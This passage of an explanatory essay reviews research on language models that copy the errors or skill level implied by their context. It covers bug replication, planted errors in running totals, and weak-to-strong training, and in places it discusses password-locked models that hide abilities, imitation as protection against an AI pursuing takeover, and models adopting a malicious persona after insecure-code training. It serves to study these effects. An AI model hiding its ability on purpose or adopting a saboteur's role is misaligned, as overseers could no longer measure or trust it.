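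This result resembles the chess position in which most players take the pawn. The researchers chose places where a person had made a mistake, so a good predictor of human code should often make a mistake there too, even if the rest of the file is excellent. They also dropped every case where the fix changed anything else, so that the earlier code would fit the buggy and fixed versions equally well. The study therefore shows that the models repeat human errors, but not that bad code in the prompt causes more of them.

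Adding comments generated by another program to the prompt made most of the models less likely to reproduce the bugs. This may be simply because a comment can describe what the next statement should do. But even comments generated from the buggy code lowered Codex's ratio of bugs to fixes. Commented code may look like the work of a careful programmer and so raise the model's estimate of quality, although a comment on buggy code may also still describe most of what the programmer intended.

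Chat models also reproduce old bugs. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on 546 bugs from a public collection. GPT-4 wrote the correct line in 12.27% of these cases, compared with 29.85% in ordinary code. The models averaged 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones. Of the buggy lines, 44.44% were identical to the original bug, rising to 82.61% for GPT-4o.

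So many exact matches suggest the models remembered some of these bugs from training, since software researchers use the collection widely. The lower accuracy may also mean that people make mistakes where the code is hard to write. Guo and colleagues judged each line by its similarity to the old bug and the fix, without running it, so a correct line with unusual wording might not be counted as correct.

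But memory doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. *Model See, Model Do* (2026) reports that code models tended to reproduce bugs even though their training data contained more fixes than bugs overall. Which version a model had seen mattered a lot, but some models still preferred the bug when they had seen the fix more often. None of these three studies varied how buggy the surrounding code was, so they don't show how strongly buggy context affects coding models newer than Codex.

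### Planted errors in a running total

An experiment with simple arithmetic did vary the share of errors in the context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names one word, and the model adds its number to a running total and replies with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm", worth 88, and "coach", worth −31, the correct replies are 88 and 57.

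The first tests used two families of chat models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, answering without reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, though a constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would have been enough to produce errors in that many runs, since 0.955¹⁵ is about 0.5.

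A longer text could cause this decline by itself. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. After a history with no errors, the models were still less accurate than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, and this additional decline is self-conditioning.

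Larger models handled long tasks better, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Chat models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. The paper gives these accuracies only in a graph, and the caption makes a stronger claim than the main text, that self-conditioning increases with model size. As with Codex, part of that increase may arise because larger models start from a higher accuracy and so can drop further.

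Sinha and colleagues attribute the effect to the models' training, much of which rewards predicting the most likely next token. They compare it to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Just as correct examples teach the model what to do, its own wrong answers can teach it to make errors. They also suggest that the model drifts towards a personality that makes errors, which is similar to the idea that it lowers its estimate of the author's skill. Outside the experiment, the errors in the history are the model's own, so treating them as evidence of an unreliable author is an auto-suggestive delusion.

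Removing the evidence by keeping only the most recent turns helped a Gemma3 model stay accurate for longer, although it also shortened the context. This works here because the model needs only the last total, which is not true of most tasks. Telling models to check their previous answer gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up the context and contained mistakes.

The researchers also looked for the effect in failed runs by agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on a test of general research questions, 33% on an online shopping test and 48% on a test of household chores described in text. These estimates are loose because they rest on written descriptions of agents repeating earlier mistakes, and an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it can't find another approach.

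### Models that reason before answering

When the researchers turned on the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, planted errors had no visible effect. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Kolasani and colleagues found something similar in chess, where a record full of random moves did no clear harm to reasoning models.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing the text towards getting the answer right. The models may also treat each turn more independently because the history leaves out their reasoning from previous turns. Reinforcement learning can't be sufficient, because the Qwen3 models became vulnerable again with the reasoning mode off. Reasoning isn't sufficient either, because Gemma3 models, which were only told to think step by step, still got worse as the share of errors in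 their history rose. However, that history contained flawed reasoning as well as wrong answers, so the comparison is not exact.

The researchers read some of the reasoning and found that the Qwen3 models did not refer back to their earlier answers. This is puzzling because a model can update a running total only by using the previous total or by adding up every word so far. Adding everything up again would give the true total, which the paper's definition of accuracy would mark as wrong whenever it didn't follow from the planted total. Either the models used the latest total without mentioning it, or the scoring in this test differed from the definition.

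### Incompetence, copying or a lost total

The running-sum result resembles the chess effect but could have a different cause. The model may infer that whoever is answering is careless, as a chess model infers that the players are weak. It may instead copy the pattern in the earlier answers, which no longer match the sums, or it may lose track of the total.

The scoring method rules out the simplest version of the last explanation. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the total it last reported, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake doesn't make every later answer wrong. The histories also had the same length and format whatever the share of errors, so the last total should have been about equally easy to find.

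*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored different parts of a long task separately. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, processed up to 400 short records. For each record, it had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers, or else report that it had seen the code before. Its own answers stayed in the context.

Over 20 runs, the model's count was right in all 8,000 steps. Errors in copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% of steps, with no clear rise. But the model got worse at recognising repeated codes, with its error rate rising from 0.19% in the first 200 steps to 1.1% in the rest. If the model had simply come to predict a careless worker, it should have got worse at all three parts. The record contained so few errors, though, that it still looked like careful work, so this is only weak evidence against inferred incompetence.

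The error rate also seems to rise without earlier errors. When Serval counted only steps with no mistakes before them, mistakes about repeated codes still went from about 0.1% of steps to over 1%. That figure comes from five late errors in each of two sets of runs. Late steps are harder partly because there are more codes to remember and some of the repeats are much farther apart.

In another test, Serval changed the count in one of the model's own answers, around step 100, to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model carried on from the wrong number and never corrected it. Those later answers would be correct under the running-sum study's scoring, because each one added 1 to the count before it. So the count depends entirely on the number already in the text, but one planted error didn't make the model worse at counting. The task required the model to carry the previous number forward,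 so this behaviour doesn't show how the model produces the count internally.

Extra text disrupted the count much more than time did. Adding an irrelevant block before every record made the count fail in all 20 runs of 400 steps, but a reminder of the last correct count prevented this. The table covers runs of 200 steps.

| Text added before the records | Runs with a wrong count | Share of answers with a wrong count |
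|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant block and neutral text | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Irrelevant block and one reminder after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |
| Irrelevant block and a reminder every time | 0 of 20 | 0% |

The neutral text was as long as the reminder, so the added length can't explain why the reminder worked. A single reminder was unreliable. It restored the count for at least five steps in 8 of the 15 runs that needed it, and 4 of those 8 later went wrong again. So a model can lose count in a long text without any inference about competence, and restating the count can fix this. In a real task, the correct count would have to come from outside the model.

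The runs with irrelevant text also give a rough test of whether errors in one task spread to others. In the longer runs, 63% of the answers had a wrong count, but the model's error rate on copying and adding was 0.58%, about the same as the 0.77% without the added text. A careless worker would presumably make more mistakes on all of the tasks. But chance could still hide a moderate increase, and many of the wrong counts probably continued from an earlier slip, so the answers may not have looked especially careless.

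This doesn't settle why planted errors lowered accuracy in the running-sum task. Serval tested a wrong count and extra text on one small model, in a task where the count only goes up by 1, while Sinha and colleagues planted many errors in a task that combines looking up a number with adding it. Copying and inferred incompetence are also hard to tell apart in principle. In the mixture formula from chess, both shift weight towards authors who could have written the record, but they differ in how much else those authors would get wrong.

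The Codex experiment is clearer evidence that the model inferred incompetence, because the new problem had no running total to lose track of and called for a different function from the buggy ones in the prompt. The model might still have picked up a type of bug, such as a loop that stops one step early. Sorting its new bugs by type would show whether they resembled the ones in the prompt.

Serval's records would allow a similar check for long tasks. Researchers could plant wrong sums in a large share of the earlier answers and leave the counts, codes and reports of repeats correct. If the model then made more mistakes only in its sums, it would probably be copying the pattern of wrong sums. If it also began to miss repeated codes, it would be predicting a careless worker.

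## What the effect implies for imitation as a training objective

The output of a model trained to predict text depends partly on who seems to be writing. A weak answer may mean that the model can't do better, or that it is predicting a writer who wouldn't. The difference matters to anyone who tests a model, trains it to imitate people, or relies on that imitation to keep it safe.

### Weak answers from able models

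A test measures what a model does with a particular prompt, so the score may understate what the model can do if the prompt looks like a weak writer wrote it. To study this, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models by training them to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't.

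In their terms, a model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to a representative set of prompts. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself would produce such answers. For translation, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. By the same standard, a chess prompt may include a header with two 2800 ratings but not a list of Stockfish's best moves.

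A little further training usually recovered the hidden ability without the password. A single good demonstration was often enough for tasks with long answers, such as writing code, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem also recovered the ability on other kinds, even some that the researchers had locked with different passwords.

Adding Karvonen's skill vector made his chess models play better after a random opening, so it worked somewhat like the password in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments. But Greenblatt and colleagues hid their models' abilities on purpose, because they knew of only a few natural cases. Their results show that hidden ability can be easy to recover, but they don't measure how much of it ordinary models have.

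According to Willison, the blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play chess almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by adding examples to the prompt and having the model repeat the earlier moves. Neither change specifies which move to play, so GPT-4o already had an ability that it didn't show with the plain chat prompt. However, repeating the moves probably helps mainly by making the board easier to follow, so a low skill estimate may not have caused the weaker play with the plain prompt.

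Weak output, however, doesn't prove that a model has hidden strength. If every prompt fails, the ability may be missing, or nobody may have found the right prompt. Further training is a stronger test, but it requires either good demonstrations or a way to recognise good answers. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained a password-locked model on demonstrations from a weaker model, it did better than the weaker model but worse than it did with the password. In chess, an engine can supply better moves than any language model is likely to find. In fields without a comparable way to judge answers, testers could miss an ability that exceeds their own.

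### Whether a better predictor would try to win

The training penalty does not push models to lose the effect as they get larger. If 60% of players make a mistake in some position, a small model that has learned the position poorly might give that mistake a probability of only 50%. A larger model that predicts better would give it a probability closer to 60%, and so would be more likely to make the mistake. In other positions, better prediction means finding the good moves that strong players find. A larger model should therefore play better when continuing strong games and copy mistakes more accurately when continuing weak ones. In the Codex experiment, the gap was wider for larger models, which fits this prediction but may only reflect their higher starting scores.

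Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that a model trained on human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it. He imagines a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The writer only has to multiply the primes, but a model that predicts them from the product has to factorise it, which is far harder for large numbers. A chess file that records Stockfish's evaluation after each move would pose a similar problem, because the model would have to work out a number that the person who made the file only had to copy.

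Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. An actress who can guess which errors someone will make can play that person convincingly without being as error-prone herself. He describes training as teaching a model to predict human error rather than imitate it. This distinction concerns what the model has to compute. The training penalty is the same whichever word is used, and a perfect predictor sampled at temperature 1 makes errors as often as the people it predicts.

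He also says in his post that predicting text is a harder task than being a human, and several readers objected. One argued that neither task has a fixed standard of success, so it is unclear what the comparison means. Another pointed out that a claim about the training task doesn't establish what the trained model is. Defenders read the claim more modestly, to mean that training continues to reward better prediction after a model reaches human ability.

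The modest claim is convincing, but rewarding better prediction doesn't guarantee that a network can predict better. The strongest Maia model, for example, is rated hundreds of points below the players it copies. The claim is also compatible with the argument about scale, because a model can represent things that its moves don't show, as Jiao and colleagues found with Maia-2. Scale can therefore make a model more capable without changing what its training rewards.

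### Copying people as a safety measure

Training to win rewards whatever wins, including methods that nobody intended. Training to copy people seems safer because their behaviour is familiar. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers a "copycat", an AI system that predicts what its user would do and does it. Such a system wouldn't carry out an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would. He finds this protection attractive because it is simple and rules out most catastrophes at once.

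People may be bad at the task, but he thinks the machine could instead learn from a person helped by another AI system. His main objection to imitation is that a machine can't copy a person exactly, and the closest copy it can manage may be a bad one.

His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds in about 3 seconds 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures. With the penalty used to train language models, the robot's average penalty is

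−(0.95 log π(fast success) + 0.05 log π(failure))

The robot can't succeed quickly, so it can't reduce the first term. It can reduce the second only by failing more often, so the best copy fails every time. Slow success, which is what the user wants, earns no credit because the person never succeeds slowly.

The same thing can happen in chess. Suppose that in some position, strong players find a winning combination 57% of the time, make a tempting blunder 40% of the time, and play a safe, quiet move the other 3%. A model that can't calculate the combination can only spread the 57% across the 28 other legal moves that might start it, which gives each about 2%. The blunder is then the most likely single move, so at a temperature near zero the model plays it every time, while the players do so only 40% of the time. The quiet move would be better for the model, but it gets only 3% because strong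 players rarely need it.

A more capable model could learn the combination, just as a faster robot could copy the successful stacks. The problem therefore shrinks as models improve, but it remains wherever people can do something that the model can't. Christiano suggests maximising either the result or a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour. He regards this as sensible but would still like to avoid some of the risks of maximisation.

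The compromise used in chess search only partly helps, because it multiplies the probability that a human would take each action by a factor that depends on the action's score. If people never stack the blocks slowly, that probability is zero and no score can raise it. But if the model gives slow stacking even a small probability, the robot can choose it when the penalty for departing from human behavior is weak enough.

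Christiano's copycat predicts one known user, whereas a language model predicts many writers. Janus, the pseudonymous writer behind the anecdote about the super-smart AI, proposed in 2022 that such a model is best understood as a simulator. The model repeatedly predicts a piece of text and adds it to the record, and characters appear in the resulting text. In a chess record, White and Black are both characters. Either may be trying to win, or may be a beginner, without the model itself trying to do anything.

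Yudkowsky ends his post by rejecting the simulator view as well. He argues that working out exactly who is speaking is a hard part of prediction, so it is a mistake to picture a model that can be anybody plus a simple device that picks the character. One reader replied that Yudkowsky hardly argues against the simulator view in the post and should have addressed it openly.

The chess experiments don't decide between the two accounts. Karvonen's probes suggest that a model estimates how strong the players are, which fits both accounts, and both predict weak play after a record of weak play. They differ more over whether a very capable predictor would think at all like the people it predicts, and experiments on small chess models can't settle that.

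On either view, imitation gives a weaker guarantee when there are many people to copy. The copycat does only what its user would do, while a language model is guaranteed only to do what someone in its data would do, which rules out much less. Suppose one writer in 1,000 would sabotage a program, and the text so far is 100 times as likely to come from such a writer as from any other. The chance that the model is continuing a saboteur's text is then about 9%. A developer can remove such writers from the data, as OpenAI removed games by players rated below 1800. This lowers the initial probability of a saboteur, but it doesn't determine what the model will do with text that looks like a saboteur's.

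### When the teacher is weaker than the student

People who train a model to do something better than they can will give it some wrong answers. If the model copies those too, it will learn to be as weak as its teachers. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested this with a small model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. One task was to find the first move of a Lichess chess puzzle.

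They trained the teacher on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers, then had it answer another 50,000. The student trained on the teacher's answers, right and wrong. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers, and measured how much of the gap the student had closed:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (same model with correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher solves 30% of the puzzles, the student 50% and the model trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered 40% of the gap between the teacher and that model. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also solve 30% and recover none of the gap.

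Students nearly always did better than their teachers. On chess puzzles, the share recovered could exceed 40% when the teacher was only a little smaller than the student, but it was close to zero with the smallest teachers. For a given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share. Some large students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model without this training, which means that training on the weak answers had hidden ability the model already showed.

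The students also copied some of their teachers' errors. On all the tasks, the rate at which student and teacher agreed was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, which can happen only if they share some wrong answers. But larger students agreed with their teachers less. On language tasks, where the researchers looked separately at questions the teacher got wrong, larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's errors.

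This seems to contradict the argument that better predictors copy weakness more closely. The students probably had too little data to learn the teacher's errors. A student trained on unlimited data should copy the teacher perfectly, but one trained on 50,000 puzzles may learn what kind of answer to give without learning the teacher's particular mistakes. On some language tasks, students with much weaker teachers improved early in training and then got worse as they began to fit their teachers' wrong answers.

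The researchers warn that human teachers could be easier to copy than the small models that taught in their experiment. Their students had not learned to predict small models beforehand, but a model trained on human text has had a lot of practice predicting people. It may already have a good idea of the mistakes a 1500-rated chess player makes. If a player with that rating then supplies the training answers, the model could learn to play at that level instead of using everything it knows.

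The chess results improved when the first teacher trained a slightly larger model, which trained a larger one, which then trained the student. Each step used 50,000 new puzzles. This helped the largest students most, but preliminary tests found little benefit on language tasks and none in predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

In a further test, models were trained on correct answers to easy puzzles, rated no higher than 1300 and in some runs no higher than 800. Their average results improved, but on puzzles rated 2000 or more they did about as well as before or slightly worse. The training answers contained no errors to copy, so the models may have learned to expect easy solutions. This is similar to a low skill estimate, except that it concerns the difficulty of the puzzles instead of the skill of the players.

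Later work reduced the harm from weak teachers by leaving out their doubtful answers. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether the teacher's answer was right. They then trained the student only on the answers the network scored highest. The table gives the share of chess puzzles solved by four students from the Qwen3 and OLMo2 families of language models.

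| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student, random answers from teacher | Student, trusted answers from teacher | Student, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B → 1.7B | 6.9% | 22.1% | 25.4% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| OLMo2 1B → 7B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.2% | 52.9% |
| OLMo2 1B → 13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

In the Qwen3 results, about 93% of the teacher's unfiltered answers were wrong, if it was as inaccurate on the training puzzles as on the test. The largest student trained on them still solved 38.1% of puzzles, almost as many as when trained on correct answers. The teacher's errors may have been too scattered for the student to learn, while it could learn the required format even from wrong answers. Format matters a lot here, since all the models scored zero on this test before training.

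How much a student loses evidently depends on more than its teacher's accuracy. The OLMo2 teacher was right four times as often, but its students fell much further short. By OpenAI's measure, the 13-billion-parameter student recovered about 38% of the gap with random answers and 50% with trusted ones. Perhaps this teacher's errors were more regular and so easier to copy, but the paper does not test this.

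The filter also still needs correct answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the chess filter on solved puzzles from the same collection. About 95% of the answers it kept were correct, and it tended to keep easier puzzles. When the researchers replaced the wrong answers with the official ones, the largest Qwen3 student scored 43.6%, close to the 44.1% it scored with the teacher's own answers. Most of its lead over the student trained on correct answers to random puzzles must therefore come from which puzzles the filter chose.

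Easier puzzles alone don't explain the lead, because random answers to puzzles of matching difficulty gave only 35.9%. Passing the training through successively larger Qwen3 models, with a filter at each step, raised the largest student to 48.2%. So a weak teacher doesn't have to hold a student back, at least when someone can check enough of the teacher's answers to learn which to trust.

### What further training changes

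Developers train chat assistants well beyond prediction, so people disagree about how much of this applies to them. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes one side as stressing the further training and the other as seeing it as layers added to a machine that still predicts text. The post calls this a confusion of levels. At the level where an AI system predicts the next token, a person's brain also predicts its next sensory input, and prediction doesn't fully describe either.

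That argument shows why "it only predicts text" is a poor objection to a claim about ability. It doesn't establish how an assistant will respond to a record full of mistakes; we need experiments to find that out.

Evidence from 2025 suggests that chat training alone does not remove the effect. In the running-total task, planted errors made even large chat models less accurate. The Qwen3 models resisted the errors only in reasoning mode, so they still had the tendency to continue a record containing errors.

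Chat training can also have the opposite effect. Assistants told to answer like weak students often answered too well. An instruction to act badly may therefore have too little effect on an assistant, even though a bad record may lower the quality of its answers without anyone asking for it.

Some of the further training is also imitation, since developers often train assistants on demonstrations, and the assistant then copies the level of the people or models that supplied them. Rewarding answers that human raters prefer is closer to training the assistant to win, but it rewards only what the raters recognise as good. When OpenAI's researchers trained a strong model to predict these preferences from a weaker model's judgements, it usually recovered only about 10% of the gap between the weaker model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on the human preferences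 themselves. This was far less than on language tasks. Raters who miss a mistake may therefore reward it, even though the assistant could have avoided it.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that the limits of a pure text predictor no longer mattered much in practice by 2024, because of such training and the use of generated data. For overall ability this is largely right, since developers no longer rely on prediction alone. But the running-total results come from models that had this further training. They don't cover the strongest systems of 2026, which may be less affected.

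### From skill to values

Nothing in the formula for the skill estimate is specific to skill. Let v stand for any trait that affects what people write, such as honesty or malice:

p(v | text) ∝ p(v) × p(text | v)

If honest and dishonest people tend to continue a text differently, a good predictor should estimate which kind of person wrote it. Skill is easier to estimate than honesty because it affects almost every move in a chess game, whereas a dishonest programmer may write the same code as an honest one for hundreds of lines. Most text is therefore weak evidence of its writer's values, although a single hidden back door could reveal a great deal about them.

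An accidental bug suggests a careless programmer, and careless people aren't especially likely to be malicious. So a model that writes worse code after ordinary bugs, as Codex did, won't necessarily become more willing to cause harm. Deliberate flaws should affect the model's values more, because they are more likely to come from someone who meant to do harm.

Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and others that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Information about the user changed the model's answers, much as a chess opponent's blunders change its moves. This shows that the effect can extend beyond games, but the finding concerns the quality of answers more than the values behind them.

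Researchers have also found that further training on insecure code can make a chat model give hostile answers to unrelated questions. One reading is that the model came to predict a malicious character, not just a bad programmer. But this training changed the model's parameters, whereas a model can revise its estimate of skill without any change to them. The result makes a link between code and values more plausible, but it doesn't show that a few lines of bad code in a prompt would have the same effect.

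Values are also harder to measure. An engine can score a chess move, and automated tests can check a program, but a hostile sentence may belong to a role that the model drops in the next conversation. A cleaner experiment would give a model the same new programming task after showing it correct, accidentally buggy or deliberately harmful code. Researchers could count ordinary bugs and deliberate harm separately in its code. If accidental bugs led only to more bugs, the model would be inferring skill alone. If they also led to deliberate harm, its inferences about skill and values would be linked, and a careless prompt would create a safety problem as well as poor code.
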